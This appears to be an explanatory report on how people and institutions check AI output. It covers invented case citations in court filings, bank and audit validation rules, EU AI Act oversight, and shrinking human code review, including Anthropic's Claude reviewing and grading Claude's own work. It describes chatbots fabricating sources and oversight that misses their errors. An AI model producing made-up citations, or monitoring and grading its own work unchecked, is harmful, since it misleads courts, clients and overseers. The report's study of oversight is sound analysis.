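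The other weakness is how reviewers understand their job. Before chatbots, a citation in a draft was fairly good evidence that somebody had found the decision, since inventing one took effort and could end a career. A senior lawyer could reasonably concentrate on whether the argument was persuasive and the facts were right. Mason did roughly this, and it might have worked tolerably well if the person who wrote the draft had read the cases. A citation from a chatbot is not evidence that anybody has read anything, but reviewers may still check drafts the way they did before.

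Checking that each case exists would catch only some of these errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases by the company LawDistrict. About 53% were citations to cases that did not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. To catch the last two kinds, somebody has to open the decision, and to catch a misdescription, she also has to understand it.

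### Checking earns little credit

Reviewers may also skip the sources because nobody rewards them for looking. The economists Fahn and Li argue that employers judge people on visible deliverables, such as reports and slides, while checking is slow, laborious and mostly invisible. AI makes the deliverables easy to produce, so a worker can meet expectations with very little thought. Fahn and Li call this a rational response to how employers reward work, not a failure of work ethic.

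*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It models an employer who cannot write a worker's effort into a contract and has to motivate it with pay. In the model, AI reduces the effort needed for all work, but most for work that is merely satisfactory. Suppose a satisfactory report used to take an analyst 40 units of effort and an excellent one 100, and AI reduces these to 10 and 80. Both are now easier, but the extra effort for an excellent report has risen from 60 to 70. The employer has to offer a bigger reward to get an excellent report, and may settle for satisfactory ones even when excellent ones would create more value overall.

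If this is right, paying people to check should help. Another theoretical paper, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), simulates workers who decide whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In its main example, the employer's payment makes up for a fifth of the effort a worker puts into checking. With this modest reward, more of the simulated workers check the output, and fewer lower the quality of the work by delegating to AI. The size of the benefit depends on the worker's abilities. But employers can only reward checking they can see, and Mason's final look-through would have been hard to tell from a careful reading.

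Both models show that the incentive problem is logically consistent, but neither shows that it caused any particular failure. Nothing in Cushing's order suggests that the Chicago lawyers skipped checking the cases because of how the firm paid them.

### Drafts from outside the field

A junior analyst who drafts a report on Polish hospitals normally learns something about them. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe people who use AI to generate reports and proposals in fields where they have no expertise, then send the results to an expert for a "sanity check". The expert is the first person to handle the document who could recognise a mistake.

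Tate and Yang estimate that an author used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and a reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now roughly reversed. A person using AI can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but a reviewer needs hours to correct it. If a proper review takes four hours, one person producing a report every half hour would keep eight experts busy. In Tate and Yang's account, experts sometimes have to let problems pass, and some burn out and leave. Their replacements may be more junior people who are more willing to sign.

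The 80% and 20% figures come from an opinion article that draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so they are impressions rather than measurements. The mechanism is still plausible, because a chain of review usually has one or two real experts, and managers chose that number when drafts arrived only as fast as people could write them.

Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows that similar errors can get through a large professional firm outside the legal profession. In 2025 the government published the 237-page report, which reviewed a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic work that did not exist. Deloitte later issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI, and in October 2025 the firm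 agreed to refund part of its fee. Fahn and Li list a misattributed legal quotation among the errors, and add that the report's broad conclusions may still have been defensible.

Deloitte and the government department presumably each had people who were supposed to read the report before publication. Neither has published an account like Cushing's, so it isn't clear who read what. An outsider who knew the literature found the problem, just as outside lawyers found the problems in Chicago and New York.

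### How much of this is carelessness?

A simpler explanation is that some people are careless, and AI lets them be careless faster. Cushing leaned towards this view. He wrote that lawyers did their work well or badly long before AI, and that the duties at issue are centuries older than electronic research.

There is a good deal of evidence that careless individuals were to blame. Malaty submitted authorities she had not read in three motions in the Chicago case, as well as in the case that cost her ten dollars. Feldman continued after a judge had told him to stop. Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. About half the firms consisted of a single lawyer, so there was often no organisation to blame. Pfefferkorn also describes lawyers with heavy caseloads, too little support and health or family problems, so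 "careless" seems a little harsh for some of them.

But carelessness explains how an error gets into a draft better than it explains why reviewers miss it. Organisations set up chains of review because they expect some authors to be careless. Malaty's mistake explains how *Mack* got into the motion, but three other lawyers at the firm then let it through. They may all have been careless too, but it is more useful to ask why nobody was responsible for reading the motion carefully.

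The two explanations lead to different remedies. Goldberg Segalla fired Malaty and retrained its lawyers on AI, which removed one author who didn't check and may have improved others. Those steps would not catch the next invented case if the lead lawyer still reads for typos and assumes the appellate specialist has read the law.

The database can't show how often each explanation applies. A researcher could compare them by planting false citations in drafts at several firms and varying whether each draft goes to one reviewer, several reviewers or an assigned cite-checker. If assigning a cite-checker made a large difference among lawyers of similar ability, how firms organise review would matter more than the reviewers' character.

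### Have sanctions and certification rules reduced the cases?

Sanctions had no visible effect for the first three years. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Cushing wrote in December 2025 that earlier penalties had not "stemmed the tide". But AI use was also growing quickly, and the numbers might have risen faster without penalties.

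Most penalties have been small. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that about 19% of incidents led to fines, and that most American fines were below $5,000. In Vaquill's data, 158 of the 587 lawyer entries included a payment above one dollar, and the median of those payments was $3,000. Looking up 58 cases at ten minutes each takes nearly ten hours, which costs about $2,900 at $300 an hour. A lawyer who thought only about money might skip the check, since she would be fined only if somebody caught her. The risk to her job and reputation is probably a stronger deterrent. A few courts have also imposed much harsher penalties. Vaquill lists one matter with more than $110,000 in penalties and fees, and another in which a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

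The worldwide numbers have recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. His current total implies 944 decisions from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December, so he seems to have added well over 200 older decisions since then.

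There is still some reason to think the fall is real. The database grew by about five cases a day between late December and 10 October, and by about three and a half a day over the next six weeks. Lawyers were not obviously using AI less. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, students who work at law firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use grew while new cases slowed, detected errors per AI-assisted filing probably fell too.

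The decline is also from a very high level. The third quarter of 2026 still had 376 decisions, well above the quarterly average for 2025, which would be 236 even if all 944 earlier decisions dated from that year. The decline may not be happening everywhere, either. A British tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026), up from 76 eight weeks earlier (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026).

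Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, chains of review may be no better than before and just have fewer invented cases to catch. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about each invented case. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the scholar behind the new figures warns that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations. A count of fake cases would not include a weak argument that cites real ones.

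Some courts have added their own rules. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a certification rule on AI, Vaquill reports, while the Ninth Circuit imposed two years of certification on one firm it had sanctioned. At least one federal judge in Illinois bans generative AI from filings. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, describes a case in which she presumed that a man without a lawyer was still using it after several warnings.

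A lawyer's signature already certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, so another certificate may not help. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks of AI and then file invented cases anyway. But a more specific certificate would make some excuses harder to use. Mason argued that the Illinois rule required him to read the motion but didn't say what reading involved. He could hardly have argued that if he had certified that every cited case existed.

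None of these sources compares courts that have such rules with similar courts that don't, and it is too early for the totals to show much. Cushing ruled on sanctions nearly nine months after the Chicago lawyers filed their motion, and Failla ruled more than seven months after Feldman's first brief. At that pace, many of the first filings under Florida's rule won't lead to decisions until 2027.

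## What rules exist for checking tools, and do they cover generative AI?

Workplaces tested their tools long before chatbots existed, and some of the rules for doing so are as demanding as those for checking people. But most of the rules were written for tools that do a defined job in a stable way. US bank regulators have left generative AI out of their main guidance on checking models, and the strictest European duties do not apply yet.

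### Calibrating an instrument

In 1215 Magna Carta called for a single measure of wine, ale and corn throughout England. Inspectors in many countries still test shop scales and petrol pumps by calibration, which means comparing an instrument's readings with a known standard.

Suppose the hospital-bed company weighs steel parts on a scale. At the yearly check, a technician puts a 1,000-gram reference weight on it, and the display shows 1,002 grams. She records the 2-gram error, the date, the reference weight and the uncertainty of the comparison. She adjusts the scale or tells staff to subtract 2 grams. A laboratory has compared her reference weight with a more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard. Somebody takes a measurement at every step, unlike in a chain of people vouching for one another.

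If the scale is off by 9 grams the following year, she can't tell when it drifted. The company then has to find out which parts were weighed on it since it last passed a test, and whether the error mattered. Retesting on a schedule limits how much work a faulty scale can affect.

A few tests of a scale can cover thousands of weighings, because the scale does only one thing and its error changes slowly over time and smoothly from one weight to the next. If it reads 2 grams high at both 1,000 and 2,000 grams, it almost certainly reads about 2 grams high at 1,500.

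### Validating a bank's models

A bank's models are harder to test than a scale. If a model estimates how likely each borrower is to default, the bank may have to wait years to find out whether the estimates were right. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on checking such models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

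The central idea was effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by people with the skill and standing to change how it is used. In the 2011 version, this depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, lacks competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the traders can ignore them. The regulators therefore detailed reviewers' pay, reporting lines and authority to challenge the developers.

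Validation, the process of testing whether a model performs as expected, had three parts. The examples are for a model that predicts loan defaults.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Do the design, assumptions and data make sense? | Reviewers ask why the model ignores borrowers' other debts |
| Ongoing monitoring | Does the model still work as conditions change? | Staff check whether new borrowers resemble those in the original data |
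| Outcomes analysis | Did the predictions come true? | Staff compare predicted defaults with actual ones |

Outcomes analysis is the closest to calibration. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting, about 20 should default. If they default independently of one another, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000\times0.02\times0.98}\approx4.4$. So 24 defaults would be unremarkable, while 45 would suggest that the model is wrong. But many borrowers may default at once in a recession, so reviewers also have to judge whether 45 defaults reflect a flaw in the model or the state of the economy.

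Such rules did not guarantee good reviews. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new way of calculating how much a portfolio run from London might lose. Staff operated it by copying numbers between spreadsheets, and one spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the portfolio look safer than it was. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, although the flawed model was only one cause.

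### The 2026 guidance and its footnote

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but describes them in much less detail. Reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made, but the agencies now consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation.

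They also made the guidance easier to ignore. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to work out suitable controls for these systems. The exclusion may make little difference to ordinary chatbot work, because SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's prose summary of a loan application probably wouldn't meet that definition. But the footnote also excludes a language model that gives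 each borrower a probability of default, even though bank reviewers know how to test that kind of output.

In the bulletin announcing SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would request information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the request does not seem to have appeared by late November. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' IT, including their use of AI agents, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

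Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as expecting that banks may expand their use of generative AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC also acknowledges that the industry is still working out how to validate it.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Under the framework, examiners should look at the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can make payments may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

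The framework also covers whether human oversight is real. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject an output, and having to approve many outputs can undermine her work. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

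The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework. In a footnote, it says the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but it does not name the person or describe the checks.

### Why one validation does not cover every answer

Chatbots are hard to validate partly because they change. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its developer may update it without the user noticing. According to Steptoe's summary of the framework, testing such a system at a single point in time may not be enough. A bank can partly address this by testing more often, but a harder problem would remain even if the chatbot never changed.

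A bank mainly needs its default model to be right on average, because it lends to thousands of people and charges enough interest to cover the expected losses. The manager with the Warsaw memo needs one particular answer to be right, and validation measures only how often such answers are right.

Suppose her company tests a chatbot on 200 market questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1.5%, the chance of finding none would be about 5% ($0.985^{200}\approx0.05$), so the company can be fairly confident that the error rate on similar questions is below 1.5%. If staff ask 10,000 such questions a year, up to 150 answers could still be wrong, and the test doesn't identify which ones.

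Longer answers are more likely to contain errors. If each statement in a memo has a 99% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, a memo with 50 statements is free of errors only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}\approx0.61$). Real errors probably cluster, because one bad source can make several statements wrong. More memos would then be free of errors, but those with errors would have more of them on average.

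The company also can't assume that a chatbot's errors change smoothly from one question to the next, as a scale's do from one weight to the next. A chatbot might give accurate figures for rented beds in Germany and the Czech Republic and invent one for Poland, because it found no Polish data. Testing the chatbot on the neighbouring countries would not reveal the invented figure.

Validation works much better for narrow uses of the same technology. If the company uses a language model only to sort invoices into 12 categories, each invoice has a right category, and staff can compare a sample of the model's choices with their own, which is much closer to weighing steel parts. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may still draw on the principles of model validation under the framework, but adapt the amount and frequency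 of checking to how much the system's outputs vary and how quickly it changes.

For open-ended work, validation can help an employer decide whether to allow a chatbot and identify the kinds of question it handles badly. Somebody still has to check individual outputs, such as the €40 million figure.

### What counts as evidence in an audit

Audit standards suit open-ended outputs better than bank guidance does, because auditors have to justify individual conclusions. A tool's good average performance doesn't justify a conclusion if the audit file lacks evidence for it.

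The PCAOB has no standard specifically on AI. It has amended two standards, AS 1105 and AS 2301, to cover technology-assisted analysis in general, and the changes fully apply to audits for 2026. CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants, explains that auditors must assess whether information they obtain or process with such tools is relevant and reliable. When they use the tools to test individual transactions, they must also investigate the items the analysis flags. Audit firms largely assume that the existing standards allow them to use AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

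CalCPA says that an AI-generated list of exceptions, or a dashboard showing no problems, is not sufficient evidence on its own. In private-company audits too, an outside auditor must be able to follow the work from the file, including what the AI did and how the team judged its output. A note saying only that the team used an AI tool would not meet this requirement.

PCAOB inspectors have already faulted some firms for using AI to pick out unusual bookkeeping entries without recording how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. CalCPA says the missing records count as a deficiency even if the AI was right, much as a lawyer can break Rule 11 by not checking a filing that turns out to be correct.

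CalCPA cites a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might demand so much documentation that defending the use of AI would cost more than checking a sample by hand. Firms might then go back to sampling in cases where the AI would have found more errors.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a late 2025 speech, a PCAOB board member raises a different concern, that AI may weaken auditors' professional skepticism. The speech cites research in which students who used language models for writing and research put in less mental effort and reasoned less well than students who used ordinary searches. The board member asks an advisory group for its views on AI and audit evidence, but the speech sets no rule.

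The speech also warns that employees can use AI to fake receipts. A receipt that looks genuine is therefore weaker evidence of a purchase than it used to be, but the auditor can still ask the supplier whether it made the sale.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported in 2025 that the largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Without that information, a firm may know how many of its teams use a tool but not whether the tool helps them find more errors.

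### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, unlike algorithm aversion.

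The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for. A system that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, whether it runs on a language model or older statistical methods, while a chatbot that drafts a market estimate normally is not. Article 14 therefore covers some uses of generative AI but leaves out most memos, reports and slides.

Even where the article applies, the people responsible may lack the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The firm that builds the recruitment system must show that it complies with the Act, but may not get enough technical detail from the model's developer. Without that detail, the employer also has a harder time overseeing the system. For example, recruiters can't easily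 tell whether the system wrongly left someone off the shortlist, even though they can reject people who are on it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

When the duties apply, it will be hard to tell whether an employer's oversight is effective, because the article sets no minimum detection rate and does not require anyone to test the overseers. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, given that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice.

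For systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera, Article 14 usually requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. Laux (2023) discusses an earlier draft of this rule in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He points out that pooling two people's judgements almost never improves accuracy much, and that adding a third person would help. He suggests the rule makes more sense as a precaution against one person having the wrong incentives.

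### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They trust the algorithm too much or too little, and judge the accuracy of its predictions badly. A government agency can still justify adopting a flawed system by promising that a person will oversee it. If the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer.

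Whether Green is right about a particular rule depends largely on what the agency would have done without it. A rule that calms doubts about an algorithm makes things worse if those doubts would have stopped the agency from using the algorithm. But if the agency would have used it anyway, without oversight, even a mediocre overseer might prevent some harm.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. It is fairly easy to say what that evidence must show. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the overseer's detection rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. If she corrects every error she detects, she makes the results more accurate only when

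$$e\times d>(1-e)\times f$$

Suppose 4% of outputs are wrong, and a checker catches half of them but introduces errors into 3% of the correct ones. In every 100 outputs, she removes two errors and adds nearly three. Checking may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more serious than those she introduces. The European Parliament proposed that people should not intervene where this would increase risks or worsen the system's performance, but the final Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not include that exception.

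Laux accepts much of Green's evidence, and his "institutionalised distrust" extends Green's approach more than it contradicts it. He suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from political theory, where the sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust a democracy partly because it distrusts its own officials, and so has elections, courts and a separation of powers. Laux proposes six principles for AI oversight and estimates how each would affect overseers' competence and incentives.

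| Principle | Example | Effect on competence | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show that overseers can do the job | Better | Better |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate outside auditors | Possibly worse | Better |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide | Uncertain, perhaps better | Better |
| Limited competence of institutions | Prevent one body from controlling all oversight | Uncertain, perhaps better | Better |
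| Justiciability and accountability | Let people appeal or sue | Better | Better |
| Transparency | Publish how the oversight works and performs | Better | Better |

Laux does not test these predictions. He is more confident about incentives than about competence. For example, an auditor who depends on an AI developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Rotating auditors weakens that reason, but the new auditor may know less about the system.

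Laux answers Green's concern about blame fairly well. If an agency has to publish how well its overseers perform, and the people affected can appeal, it can't so easily blame an overseer who never had a chance of catching the error. His answer to Green's concern about ability is weaker. If one person can't recognise a bad prediction, an appeal panel of similar people may not recognise it either, and the panel's existence may reassure the public even more. In the Chicago case, several reviewers and a personally liable signer still let *Mack* through, and accountability worked only afterwards.

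Laux also identifies a limit to Green's demand for evidence. An agency can count deaths and injuries, so it can test whether overseers prevent them. Testing whether overseers make decisions fairer is much harder, because people disagree about what is fair. A written justification could then give a false impression of certainty. This is a serious problem for an algorithm that recommends prison sentences, but much less so for most office documents, where somebody can check whether a cited case exists or whether a market figure matches its source.

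Green wrote about governments, and Laux had mainly public institutions in mind. A private company seldom has to convince the public before it lets staff use a chatbot, but it may have to convince its own board or clients. A policy of having a person review all AI output can reassure them whether or not the reviewer catches any errors. Laux's first principle, which he takes largely from Green, would require the company to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. The other principles may make reviewers more careful, but they can't do much to help reviewers who don't have the ability to recognise the errors.

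## How do software teams and AI developers check what their own models produce?

Programmers had a routine for checking one another's work before generative AI arrived. Many of them now let AI write most of their code, and AI developers use the same routine to check code that their own models write.

### How code review works

Suppose a programmer at the hospital-bed company wants the billing program to take 10% off rentals of more than 30 days. She edits a copy of the code and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her change into the shared code.

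Automated tests run the changed program on examples with known answers. For example, ten beds at €5 a day for 40 days cost €2,000, so with a 10% discount the program should produce a bill of €1,800. A colleague also reads the changed lines, asks questions, and approves the pull request or sends it back. If the change causes trouble after merging, the team can revert it, restoring the earlier code, often within minutes.

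Software is an unusually good place to check AI outputs because a program, unlike a memo, can be run and tested. A test compares the program's answer with one that somebody worked out separately, and the computer can repeat the test after every later change with almost no extra work.

But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. If the contract gives the discount from the 30th day and the programmer believed it started on the 31st, her code and her test will both be wrong, and the test will pass. The program might also let one hospital see another's bills if a user changes a number in the web address, and an ordinary billing test wouldn't check for this. Or she might have copied the discount rule into six places, and the next programmer might update only five of them. A colleague who reads the code might notice these problems, and at least two people will then understand how the program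 works.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

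The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI tools with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. Some other methods gave lower estimates.

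The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
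| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who approve without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at it.

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that went through without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many, even though people commented on more pull requests (about 65 instead of 39).

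After accounting for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026, largely because more changes bypassed careful human review.

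### Why steady reverts don't prove that quality held

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they might be expected to rise if reviewers were letting more bad code through. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they give several reasons why it can't show that quality held.

Fast growth in the number of changes lowers the measured revert rate, even if the code is no better. Suppose 2% of changes eventually need reverting, people take three months to find out, and the number of changes grows by 10% a month, which is close to the company's average pace. Each month's reverts then come from the smaller batch of changes made three months earlier, so they equal only about 1.5% of that month's changes ($2\%/1.1^3\approx1.5\%$).

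A revert also depends on somebody noticing the fault, just as a company restates its accounts only when somebody finds an error. A security hole can go unnoticed for years. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted, though it will slow down whoever changes it next.

Programmers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. That could mean that AI-written code had more bugs, or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. The researchers could not tell which, because they lacked the company's records of reported bugs. Developers who had just merged an AI-written change were more likely to submit a fix within a week, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same margin, so they may simply have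 been busier.

The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because a merge is a less reliable sign of good code when reviewers become more lenient or software approves changes automatically. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and a lot of new code, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

### Do AI-written changes get less review than human ones?

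*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates for pull requests with and without signs of AI use, using public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically lower for those with such signs, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

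The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally in the analysis. Suppose people review 80% of the changes from each of nine contributors, whether or not the changes were written with AI, but only 30% of the hundreds of AI-written changes from a tenth. The tenth contributor alone would make AI-written changes look under-reviewed overall. Something similar seems to have happened with "fleet operators", contributors who seem to run many AI agents at once. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, but their review rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

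The method can only detect AI use that leaves a trace, which it found in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. Some of the changes counted as human-written were therefore probably written by AI too, which could make any real difference between the two groups look smaller.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern at the company they studied. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. Human review became rarer as the number of changes grew, including for human-written changes. So far, there is little sign that reviewers are more lenient with a change because an AI wrote it, and better evidence that they check everything less when there is too much to review. Neither study planted errors, so they don't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

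### Should people stop reviewing code?

The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that code review works only if the author and the reviewer work at similar speeds. A competent programmer writes a few hundred careful lines a day, which a language model can produce in seconds. Reviewers who try to keep up will check less carefully and end up approving whatever arrives, so he wants AI to check what AI produces. At least one software company, StrongDM, already forbids humans to review code written by its AI agents. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes this rule from the company's instructions to the agents.

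Monperrus's essay is an opinion piece without data, but the doubling of silent approvals is roughly what he predicts. His remedy, AI review, needs separate evidence, because a difference in speed shows that people can't read everything, but not that an AI reviewer would find the errors that matter. People could also read some changes and leave others to software. He and colleagues recommend something like this, in which companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and track which code people no longer read.

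AI review doesn't seem to have solved the volume problem yet. Developers surveyed for *Level Up!* said it improved quality and speed, and they used it to draft comments, understand changes and decide where to look. Yet those who had adopted it were no less likely to struggle to keep up. This may be because teams that were already overwhelmed had more reason to adopt it.

### How Anthropic checks Claude's code

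AI developers have more experience of checking their own models' output than almost anyone, but they publish selectively about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure counts lines of code that went into the company's products and systems, while the figures of 90% or more given by Anthropic's leaders also include experiments and short scripts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, while Microsoft's chief executive had given about 30% for his company in April 2025. The companies may not be counting the same things, and none of these figures measures how much of the code anybody checked.

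At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Engineers also direct and review Claude's work, but Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic does not report what share of changes a person reads.

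In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Those bugs had got past every check in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most. Catching a third of them would be a useful addition to human review, but a poor substitute for it if the other two-thirds included bugs that a careful person could find.

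The catch rate also doesn't count false alarms. A reviewer that flags every change would catch every bug, but engineers would soon stop reading its warnings. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the code behind those incidents. The reviewer may do worse on code written by Claude, since two copies of a model can share blind spots.

### When Claude judges Claude

Some of the evidence that Claude's work is improving also comes from Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended programming sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model classified the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction.

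A user who doesn't notice an error won't correct it, so some failed sessions probably count as successes. If engineers grew busier or more trusting over those six months, the success rate could have risen even if the work didn't improve. The tasks may also have changed, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can make the success rate fluctuate in the short term.

A second measure partly guards against a biased judge. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step. It preferred the suggestion by Claude Mythos Preview, the best model tested, 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which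 the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't always favour a model. But nobody tried the suggested steps, so the result still depends on the judge's opinion of what would have happened.

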